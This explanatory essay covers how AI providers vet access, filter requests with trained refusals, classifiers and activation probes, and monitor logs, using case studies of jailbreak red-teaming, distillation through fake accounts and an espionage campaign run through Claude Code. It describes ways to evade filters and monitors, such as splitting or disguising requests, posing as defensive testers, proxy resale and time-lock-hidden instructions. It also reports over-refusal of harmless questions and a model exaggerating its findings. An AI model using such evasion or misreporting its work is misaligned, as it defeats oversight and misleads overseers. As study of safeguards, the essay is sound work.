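In nearly all these programmes, the provider writes the criteria and decides who meets them. In an October 2026 version of its programme page, Anthropic said it might reject an organisation whose main business is not defence against hackers or whose identity it cannot confirm. It also considers whether someone could divert the capabilities or compel the organisation to hand over access, and it is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. A competent testing firm could therefore be rejected because of where it works or who its clients are.

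For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews every organisation with the US government. The government can also overrule a provider. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5* reports that, about a week after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launched, the government issued an export control directive to suspend access to both. Anthropic disabled them worldwide in June 2026, according to tbreak, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations with the government's approval. A lender in Madrid that had passed every check could still have lost Fable 5 for reasons unrelated to lending.

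### A verified account is not a verified user

An identity check establishes who is behind an account, but that customer may run an application with thousands of users. The provider can tell those users apart only if the application identifies them. Providers reduce this problem for their riskiest capabilities by restricting who may benefit from the account. OpenAI forbids Daybreak customers to resell their access or build it into products for outsiders. Anthropic limits its programme to internal work unless it approves a service. In an approved "managed service", the customer's staff run the model, and its clients receive only finished work that those staff have reviewed. Anthropic doesn't yet accept requests to approve products that let clients write their own prompts.

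These restrictions reduce the number of people using an account, but they still depend on the account holder to comply. A testing firm approved only for internal work could run a client's code through its internal workspace, and those requests might look the same as permitted ones.

Purpose is harder to verify than identity. An in-house team applying for Red Team Access must confirm that someone with authority over the target system approves each test in advance. Applicants must also "attest" to their security controls, which here means that a person vouches for them, unlike the hardware-rooted attestation discussed in a later section. Both statements are cooperative controls, but they probably deter some abuse because the applicant has given a real name and could lose access.

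### Stolen keys

Credentials can also end up with people the provider never checked. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139 in US federal court. Microsoft alleged that the group had gathered customers' exposed credentials from public sources and used them to reach Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for accessing OpenAI's models. The group then resold the access, with instructions for making harmful content, including sexual images of celebrities. The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation, and in February 2025 the company named four alleged developers. Stricter identity checks on account holders would not have prevented this, because the accounts belonged to genuine customers.

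One remedy is to make stolen keys useless sooner. Anthropic's security programme requires organisations to replace keys at least every seven days, so a key stolen at a random moment works for three and a half days on average. From 15 December 2026, even the programme's lowest tier will no longer allow long-lived keys. Anthropic recommends having software prove its identity to obtain short-lived credentials. For GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised hacking model, OpenAI also checks that requests come from an approved network address, so a thief would need access to the customer's network as well as the key.

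None of this helps when someone misuses credentials they are supposed to have. The lender's analyst, for example, signs in with her own password from her own desk.

### What the checks cost

The people most likely to fail a document check may simply have the wrong documents. ryanlldridge, a user on OpenAI's forum, submitted a screen capture of an ID instead of a photograph of the physical card. OpenAI's system rejected it and would not let the organisation try again. In another thread, *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a developer blamed a rejection on a language mismatch in the document-reading software. Staff confirmed that the system did not allow a retry and suggested carrying on with older models. The developer replied that this wasn't viable and began looking for an alternative. Two forum threads can't show how common such cases are, but they show that honest customers can end up with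 a reason to evade the check. In *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*, OpenAI says it can make no exceptions. Anthropic allows several attempts and offers a form for people who run out of them.

Researchers have complained about model safeguards. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a backlash when users learned that Fable 5 would divert questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to an earlier model. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some researchers, but defends a conservative approach where the same knowledge could do harm. Anthropic responded that its newer biology safeguards fire 85% less often on harmless elementary and medical questions, and that its cybersecurity safeguards interrupt users of its coding tool about 60% less often per session. Part of the 60% drop comes from Anthropic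 now allowing Fable 5.1 to look for software flaws, so the figure doesn't measure how much better the filters have become at telling good requests from bad.

Identity checks also reduce users' privacy. TechRadar reported that some Claude users worried their identity data might be stored and used for other purposes. Anthropic says it does not train models on this data. It also says that the documents and selfies stay with Persona, the company that runs the checks, and that Anthropic can view them for purposes such as reviewing an appeal.

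Anthropic by default keeps data from its Mythos models, including prompts, for 30 days so that it can look for misuse. It is introducing an alternative for large customers, called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps the data in storage that the customer controls. Automated monitoring still runs, but by default the customer does any human review. This protects a bank's secrets well, but it also means that a bank that breaks the rules would review the evidence of its own misuse.

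Shevlane takes most seriously the objection that structured access concentrates power in the developers, who have a commercial interest in who gets access. He replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access, much as the law prohibits shops from selling alcohol to children. He also doubts that publishing models would spread power, because each user would be free to use the technology but would have no say over how others use it. Many AI tools, such as software that companies use to monitor employees, also mostly help those who already have authority or money.

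This reply is reasonable, but it applies to a system with outside oversight, and the present one has only some. OpenAI has given the US and UK governments' AI institutes access to one of its hacking models to test the model and its safeguards. That helps with accountability for the model, but it doesn't give rejected applicants anyone to appeal to. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access to its security programme "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. The US government's involvement does put a public authority above the company, but foreign customers can't vote in US elections.

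### Applying access checks to the lender's rules

A provider could make human review a condition of serving lenders. It could ask for a description of the review process and the name of a company officer who signs off on it, as Anthropic does for managed services. A lender that sent refusals without review would breach its agreement and could lose its account. But the provider would have to hear about the breach from someone else, such as a regulator or a disgruntled loan officer, so the condition adds a penalty for breaking rule A without enforcing the rule.

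Tiered access could help more with rule B if the lender wanted to exempt its compliance team's bias checks. A provider that can't tell those requests from an analyst's by reading them could separate them by account. It would give the compliance team its own workspace with permission to estimate ethnicity, and block such estimates in the workspace that the loan system uses. None of the programmes described here covers ethnicity, but their way of assigning different safeguards to different workspaces would work for this. To get an estimate, the analyst would then need a compliance colleague's credentials, or a wording that the provider's filter doesn't recognise as a question about ethnicity.

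## Can a provider's filters recognise forbidden use from the request alone?

How easily the analyst could find such a wording depends on the provider's checks. Some of these run on the provider's servers, so the calling application can't switch them off. Developers train the model itself to refuse certain requests, and providers run classifiers on requests, answers and, more recently, the model's internal activity as it produces an answer. But each check relies mainly on the text to tell forbidden uses from permitted ones, and the text isn't always enough.

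### Refusals trained into the model

During training, developers reward a model for declining harmful requests or for answering only the safe part of them. A trained refusal takes almost no extra computation and adds no delay, because the model writes it in place of an answer.

However, people can often get around trained refusals with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried thousands of automatically generated jailbreaks seeking chemical weapons information on a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had trained refusals but no other filter. The model blocked 14% of them.

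Newer models are better at refusing jailbreak attempts. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking-related jailbreak tests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of that gap may come from the choice of prompts. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), attacking models wrote the prompts for its fixed jailbreak tests specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected those models to score lower. But half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so Astra can't simply have learned to recognise that attacker's habits.

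A refusal rate of 91.5% is also less protection than it sounds against someone who keeps trying. If ten attempts each had an independent 91.5% chance of failing, the chance that all ten failed would be

0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.41

Real attempts aren't independent. A model that resists one trick will probably resist close variants of it, but an attacker can also learn from each refusal. OpenAI separately tests its models against attacking models that adjust their approach over several turns. The defending model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of the attempts. Astra also improved on earlier models in this test.

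### Classifiers on requests and answers

A separate classifier has only one task, and a provider can retrain it without changing the main model. Sharma and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, built theirs from a "constitution", a plain-language list of restricted and permitted content. For chemical weapons, it listed purifying restricted chemicals as restricted and explaining high-school chemistry as permitted. A model that had not been trained to refuse requests then wrote example requests and answers of both kinds. The team produced more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and by adding known styles of jailbreak. They also included other harmless text to limit false alarms. They could cover a new danger by adding it to the constitution and generating new examples.

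The system uses one classifier trained on requests and another trained on answers. After each token the main model writes, the answer classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Users therefore don't have to wait for a complete answer to be checked, although the answer they get may break off mid-sentence.

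Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that gets detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions in a field. Participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 of them actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. On a sample of the participants' prompts, the request classifier cut the share of successful attacks from about 14% to 2%, and adding the answer classifier cut it to 0.5%.

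One report appeared to succeed because an error in the surrounding software let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. This was a failure of complete mediation, which a better classifier would not have fixed.

The prototype was far too strict for real use, since it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chatbot. Sharma and colleagues then built a cheaper version for chemical weapons, with a longer list of permitted content. It blocked over 95% of the automated jailbreaks, compared with 14% for trained refusals alone. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The refusal figure comes from 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. The 95% is also weaker evidence than the prototype's record, because nobody had spent thousands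 of hours trying to break the cheaper version.

### Classifiers on the model's internal activity

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by Anthropic's researchers, reports two weaknesses in this design. Attackers could break up a request so that no part of it looked harmful, or obtain an answer whose meaning was clear only to someone who had also read the request. Such disguises tend to make the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally got 74% right, but it got 49% right under one disguise and 32% under another. This variation worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that weaken the model less.

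The solution was to run one classifier on the request and answer together, which was more robust but cost 50% more than the old pair of classifiers. The next version saved money by running a cheap classifier on every exchange and passing only suspicious ones to an expensive classifier. In the final version, a linear probe replaced the cheap classifier.

A probe makes use of work that the main model has already done. For each token, the model computes a long list of numbers, its activations, on the way to choosing the next token. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm:

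p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The researchers estimate that a probe on a 46-layer model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

Each label used to train the probe covers a whole exchange, which causes a problem when harmful and harmless answers share text. Suppose two answers open with the same paragraph on laboratory safety, then one explains how to make a poison and the other how to dispose of it. Ordinary training would teach the probe to treat the shared paragraph as half suspicious. The researchers gave most of the weight in training to the tokens with the highest harm scores, so the harmless opening hardly counted. They also averaged the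 probe's score over 16 tokens so that a single odd word would not trigger it.

In the final system, the probe runs on every exchange and passes about 5.5% to a classifier. For those, the score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The researchers paid attackers to test each design with eight weapons questions, and counted a jailbreak as serious if it produced reasonably detailed answers to more than five of them.

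| Design | Cost (older system = 100) | Serious jailbreaks | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier on the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a costlier one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The new system saves a lot of compute. If the older system added about the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues measured, the new one adds less than 1% to the compute needed to run the model. The gain in robustness is less certain. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, but there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Experts outside the paid programme also found universal jailbreaks for the third design in the table, though only with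 automated tools and a lot of effort.

OpenAI added classifiers on internal activity with GPT-5.6. It sometimes delays an answer while it runs extra checks, and it warns that Astra's safeguards may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks with no obvious connection to hacking.

### Independent tests

Most of these figures come from the companies that sell the models. The main outside evidence comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute, whose staff try to break the safeguards of leading models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and finds that one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other for certain kinds of malicious request. Computer Weekly reports that the time the institute needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models.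 But the institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

That remained true in 2026. In February the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's experts also found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied for the test, including longer tasks where the model acted as an agent. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) says the team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot.

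Six hours of an expert's time is an obstacle to a bored teenager, but not to a criminal group that expects to profit from the result. Safeguards also take much less time to break for harms that providers have worked on less. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the leader of the institute's red team (its group of simulated attackers) says that one model took about five hours to break on a narrow category of biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful categories. He attributes the improvement in safeguards to effort and investment, and says that more capable models aren't automatically harder to break. If a provider had never trained a classifier on ethnicity, its safeguards against that use would probably take closer to ten minutes to break.

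### A thousand forbidden requests in 100 million

Even when nobody is attacking it, a classifier can flag far more harmless requests than forbidden ones if forbidden requests are rare. Suppose a provider handles 100 million requests, of which 1 in 100,000, or 1,000 in total, are forbidden. A classifier that catches 95% of the forbidden requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones would flag 950 forbidden requests and about 100,000 harmless ones.

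True alarms: 1,000 × 0.95 = 950

False alarms: 99,999,000 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000

The provider gets about 101,000 alarms, and fewer than one in a hundred comes from a forbidden request. The classifier is working as designed, but harmless requests are so much more common that even a tiny error rate among them produces far more alarms than the forbidden requests do.

Whether this many false alarms is acceptable depends on how the provider responds to an alarm. If it sends each flagged request to a weaker model, 100,000 harmless requests out of 100 million get a somewhat worse answer, which does little harm. If a person reviews each alarm for five minutes, the reviews take about 8,400 hours. If the provider closes an account after each alarm, it could lose up to 100,000 innocent customers.

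A second, more expensive check on the flagged requests can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose it also catches 95% of the forbidden requests that reach it and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones. About 902 true alarms and 1,000 false ones remain, so nearly half are now real. Even if the second check costs 100 times as much per request as the first, it adds only about 10% to the cost of checking, because it runs on only 0.1% of the traffic. But the provider now misses 98 forbidden requests instead of 50.

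This assumes that the second check doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. If the same innocent phrases misled both checks, and the second wrongly confirmed 20% of the false alarms, 20,000 false alarms would remain and only about 4% of the remaining alarms would be real. Pairing a probe with a classifier may reduce this problem, since Cunningham and colleagues found less overlap between their judgements than between those of two classifiers.

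The second check also lets a provider miss fewer attacks, because the first check can then flag more requests. Anthropic's probe escalates 5.5% of traffic, which would be 5.5 million of the 100 million requests. The system as a whole refuses 0.05%, or 50,000. Even if all 1,000 forbidden requests were among those 50,000, 98% of the refusals would be mistakes, so the filters' result is a poor basis for accusing a customer, though still a reasonable one for withholding an answer.

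The same classifier's alarms would be correct more often where forbidden requests are more common. If 1 in 1,000 of a lender's requests asked for an applicant's ethnicity, roughly half of the alarms on that account would be correct without a second check.

### Identical text with different purposes

Better classifiers would reduce these errors, but some would remain because a permitted request and a forbidden one can be the same text. Suppose 100 people send the same question and 10 of them have a forbidden purpose. A classifier that has only the text must block all 100, including 90 permitted requests, or allow all 100 and miss the 10 forbidden ones.

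This is a daily problem in computer security. Anthropic sorts hacking-related requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign. A high-risk category in between includes breaking into systems and writing exploits, which security professionals do in their ordinary work. Anthropic says the legitimate cases differ in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". The vetting described earlier is one way to find this out.

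Biology has the same problem. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against. The blood pressure drug captopril came from research in which scientists isolated the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure collapse. Someone planning to poison people could ask for help with the same steps.

When a request is ambiguous, a provider can choose whether to risk blocking harmless use or allowing forbidden use. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. At launch, Fable 5's margin covered almost all of biology. A journalist at Understanding AI asked it "What is protein?" and was downgraded to a weaker model, according to *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. Anthropic has since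 narrowed the biology filter considerably, but in August 2026 the filter was still diverting questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design.

Even with a wide margin, people can disagree about where the line should be. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the export controls mentioned earlier followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could find the same flaws and that the work was routine defence. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, so its filters now interrupt more harmless programming work. Anthropic says researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and considered both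 extraordinarily strong. In September, Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1 but acknowledged that its filters still blocked some harmless uses.

Providers can recover some of the missing context from outside the request. OpenAI trains Astra to refuse a broader range of doubtful hacking requests from accounts that it considers high-risk. It also tests Astra on conversations about violence and self-harm in which typically no single message reveals a harmful intention but the conversation as a whole does. (Patterns spread over many separate requests belong to the next section.)

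### What a filter could do for the lender

A provider could try to write a constitution for rule B. The restricted list would include estimating a named person's ethnicity from a surname, address or photograph. The permitted list might include explaining census categories and discussing discrimination in lending. The question "Where does the surname Okafor come from?" would be hard to place on either list, because it is harmless when someone researching a family tree asks it but comes close to breaching the rule when a loan analyst does.

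Such a filter would probably catch the analyst's open request, and a classifier run on the whole exchange might also catch her request to sort surnames into five unlabelled groups. It would also block the compliance team's bias check, unless that team had the separate workspace suggested earlier.

A less visible breach would involve no question about ethnicity. If the request contains a surname and postcode, the model could in principle use them as a proxy for ethnicity when it recommends a refusal, then give income as the reason. A text classifier would find nothing in the request or the answer. A probe might detect something in the model's activations, but training it would require labelled examples of the model doing this, which would be much harder to collect than examples of people asking about poisons.

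For rule A, even a perfect filter would be useless, because the lender skips the review only after the answer has arrived.

### A proof that some filters must fail

In these cases the text lacks the necessary information. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that a filter can also fail when the text contains the information but extracting it takes too long.

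Ball and colleagues' main theorem concerns a filter placed in front of an untrusted model. The filter's builder can send the model test prompts but has no access to its internal workings. Innocent prompts must be highly varied, and the filter must accept nearly all of them and run much faster than the model. They consider the speed condition realistic, because anyone who could run a filter as powerful as the model could use the filter in its place, and would then have to ask whether the filter itself was safe.

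The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to set but slow to solve. A common kind starts with a number r and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n, where n is the product of two secret primes. Take n = 7 × 11 = 77, r = 2 and t = 10. Someone who doesn't know the primes has to do all ten squarings in order:

2 → 4 → 16 → 25 → 9 → 4 → 16 → 25 → 9 → 4 → 16

Whoever set the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Because (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, only the remainder when 1,024 is divided by 60 matters, which is 4. So the answer is 2⁴ = 16. Cryptographers believe that when the primes are hundreds of digits long and t is huge, nobody without the primes can find the answer much faster than by squaring t times, even with many computers working in parallel.

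Ball and colleagues use a time-lock puzzle to hide a harmful instruction in a prompt that looks innocent. They also construct a model that spends the time needed to solve the puzzle and then follows the instruction. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle in time, and without the solution it can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one. So if time-lock puzzles exist, no such filter can protect this model.

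Two further theorems cover a model that cooperates with malicious users, for instance by sharing a secret key with them. Even a filter with much more computing time than the model then fails, so long as it can't break the encryption. Another theorem, about filters on answers, describes situations in which no efficient filter can tell harmful answers from safe ones, even one that runs for longer than the model. It applies where the harm itself is difficult to judge. Ball and colleagues' example, which is close to the lender's case, is a complex business plan that saves money by subtly recommending the exclusion of clients with certain characteristics.

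The theorems rule out any general guarantee that an outside filter will make an arbitrary model safe. They don't show that filters fail on the models people use today, because the proof needs a model built to unlock hidden instructions. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that this model's behaviour may be contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses have turned into real ones before. In 2016, for example, a thief stole over $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) that people had regarded as a theoretical curiosity. That is a good reason for caution, but a proof about specially constructed models isn't enough to support their broader conclusion that safety can't be achieved with filters outside the model.

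The proof also does not rule out several defences. It assumes a filter with no access to the model's internals, whereas a provider can run probes on its own model. The constructed model has to unlock the hidden instruction before following it, so a trace might appear in its activations, although the proof does not guarantee that a probe would find it. The main theorem also does not cover a filter that runs for as long as the model, though few providers would want to spend that much computation on every request. Finally, hiding the instruction requires innocent prompts to vary widely, so a lender that replaced free text with six drop-down menus would leave very little room to hide one.

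## What does monitoring many calls together reveal?

An analyst at the lender may not need to disguise a question about ethnicity if she can split it into smaller ones. She could ask where the surname Okafor comes from, then ask the same about 299 other surnames, and each request would look harmless on its own. A filter checks each exchange as it happens, so it might well pass all 300. Monitoring uses stored records, so it can compare requests sent hours apart or from different accounts. Anyone who reviewed the afternoon's requests together would notice that the lender had asked about the origins of 300 surnames.

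A pattern across calls takes time to appear, and by then the provider has usually already sent the answers. Monitoring therefore does more to shorten misuse than to prevent it.

### From log entry to suspended account

A provider first logs the text of requests and answers, along with metadata such as the time, account, network address and payment card. It then groups accounts that seem to belong together. Suppose accounts 1 and 2 share a payment card, and accounts 2 and 3 sign in from the same network address. All three may have one owner, even though 1 and 3 have nothing directly in common. But the shared address might belong to a university with 20,000 students, in which case account 3 may have a different owner.

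The next step is to score the group. If one account in 1,000 innocently sends a certain kind of request, a random set of 300 accounts will contain 0.3 such accounts on average. If 200 of the 300 send it, that is too many to be a coincidence, but they might all be customers of a popular application that builds requests from the same template. The score should therefore also count signs of concealment, such as false names or accounts that start and stop at the same moment.

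People review high-scoring activity and decide what it is. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case from May 2026 that began when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Investigators looked further because the research was to take place at a military institute. They found that the request came through a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models.

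Anthropic banned the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the relays that disguised the platform's location, and told governments and other AI companies what it had found. The operator regained access within days and within weeks was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities.

Banned users return quickly, so Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against them all at once. Providers also share indicators, which are technical traces such as domain names and network addresses. Another provider can search its own logs for these without reading the first provider's conversations.

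### Sixteen million exchanges

The best-documented use of this kind of monitoring is to detect distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from distilling Claude, and Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

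| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | Basis for attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers | Metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer vision | Metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its product plans |

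This averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. The requests didn't look suspicious individually either. One example from Anthropic tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and deliver insights based on real data, with complete reasoning. Thousands of honest customers must have written something similar, but variations of this request arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. The request for complete reasoning also matters in hindsight, because written-out reasoning is especially useful for training another model.

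Anthropic identified DeepSeek's accounts partly because they behaved alike. They shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests with coordinated timing, which suggested to Anthropic that someone was spreading work across them to get more done and avoid detection. Moonshot's activity was harder to recognize as a single campaign because it used hundreds of accounts of different types.

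The companies reached Claude through commercial proxy services, which resell access that their customers can't buy directly. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running and before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic presents this as an unusual view of a campaign from start to finish. It doesn't say how many of the 13 million exchanges had already taken place when it noticed the campaign, so it may have noticed late.

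### How far to believe the accusations

None of the three companies had responded when TechInformed reported the accusations in February. In July, US officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build its Kimi K3. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the charge in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers outside the dispute thought the claim lacked evidence, and that some credited Moonshot's own technical innovations.

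Anthropic has an interest in making the accusation, because it competes with these companies and has long supported restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. It argued in the same February post that the campaigns strengthen the case for those restrictions. It hasn't published the metadata behind its attributions, so outsiders can't check them.

In a February 2026 memo, OpenAI also accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of distillation, according to Mahmood's testimony to a US congressional committee. In September, a joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), listed six companies, including all three from February. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. China's Commerce Ministry called the claims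 groundless and accused the US of double standards, according to the Associated Press (2026).

Chinese developers almost certainly train on American models' answers, since some of them have published papers about it. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents. In one 2024 paper, university researchers describe using about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to help train a version of Alibaba's Qwen model. Reuters notes that this practice, called distillation, isn't illegal. The more serious charge is that companies used thousands of fake accounts to do it, and the evidence for that is mostly in the providers' private logs. Anthropic's details, down to individual researchers, make the charge plausible, but they would be more convincing if a neutral party had examined the records.

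### The campaigns after February

Publicity and bans didn't stop the activity. In June, Anthropic told US lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, Lawfare reported. Chen and Zhang (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, that Alibaba had not responded to their request for comment. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the AI company SenseTime, who said the accusation reflected anxiety about losing technological dominance.

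In September, Anthropic put Alibaba's total for May to July at over 151 million exchanges. If the June count was complete, more than 120 million of those came after that count, at over two million a day. Otherwise, Anthropic had missed a large part of the campaign in June. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

The September report accuses seven companies, including SenseTime. Moonshot allegedly forwarded customers' requests to Claude and passed off the answers as the work of its own Kimi model. It sent almost 300,000 requests in ten days through a network of 5,380 accounts. If the traffic was evenly spread, each account sent fewer than six requests a day, so any per-account limit strict enough to catch it would have been intolerable to real customers. NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic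 Says* reports that Moonshot declined to comment, while DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which Anthropic accused of related practices, didn't respond to a request made outside business hours.

Monitoring many calls together can also expose an attack while it is being prepared. One company sent over 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for getting Claude to reveal its internal reasoning. Most of the tricks failed, and the company used the successful ones in a larger campaign. If a filter only rejects such requests one at a time, the attacker learns which tricks work. Someone who sees the requests together can recognise the experiment and may have time to block those tricks before the larger campaign begins.

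### Resold access

Distillers are only part of the proxy market. Many customers in China just want to use Claude or ChatGPT, and buy access through resellers they call "transfer stations". *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) reports on the servers that hide these users' locations. The article's title gives a figure of 80,000 but its summary gives one of over 10,800, so the scale is uncertain.

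Resale of access undermines the grouping step. Anthropic found an account, opened with a randomly generated email address, that looked like one customer but was relaying messages for more than a dozen. One of them used it for about an hour to draft a grant application for research on live orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. The account's sign-ins led back to proxies shared with a group of accounts that Anthropic had already banned. Without that link, the logs would have shown all these users as one person.

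When Anthropic suspects resale, it can require the account holder to prove who they are, and it bans those who don't. Resellers now pay other people to prove their identity instead. For *The Indonesians Paid $1 to Open Claude Accounts for Chinese Strangers*, Cheng interviewed a 24-year-old who opened an account and bought a subscription with an email address and payment card that brokers had given her. She earned 16,000 rupiah, about one US dollar, and never learned who would use the account. A student who recruited others said that some devices asked for a face check, and that the job ended if the check failed. If it succeeded, the provider had a genuine face and identity card for an account used by someone in another country.

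Feldman (2026), in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the US government already has the legal tools to pursue resellers. Legal action might deter a company with offices and bank accounts more than an individual reseller in Sumatra.

### Espionage in small pieces

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it labelled GTG-1002 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. They told the model that it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security firm, and they divided the attacks into small technical tasks that looked routine on their own. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, making thousands of requests, often several per second, a pace that a monitor can detect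 only by looking at many requests together.

Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days mapping it, banning accounts as it found them. Those ten days don't include any time the attackers were active before Anthropic noticed them.

Several security researchers complained that Anthropic had published no indicators that would let others search for the same intruders or check its account. Some also doubted that Claude had worked as independently as Anthropic claimed. Anthropic itself had reported that Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work.

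Anthropic's September 2026 report does list indicators for some cases. The company also says that the method it described in 2025 has spread to every class of attacker it investigates, from state services to individuals. Detection can still be slow. In one newer case, extortionists stole an AI access key from a victim and used it for about three weeks, partly to attack other organisations.

### What providers keep

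A provider can compare only the records it still has. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic by default kept text sent through their APIs for no more than 30 days, and Google kept text sent through its paid Gemini API for 55 days to look for abuse. Anthropic could keep text for up to two years if it had flagged the text for breaking its policies. An analyst who asked about one applicant a week would leave only four or five requests in a 30-day log, too few to show much of a pattern.

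Under zero data retention, the provider doesn't store the text of a request after processing it. Providers agree to this for approved business customers, typically ones with confidential data, such as banks and hospitals, but don't offer it with ordinary consumer subscriptions. Classifiers can still check each request as it passes through, but nobody can read it later or compare it with earlier ones.

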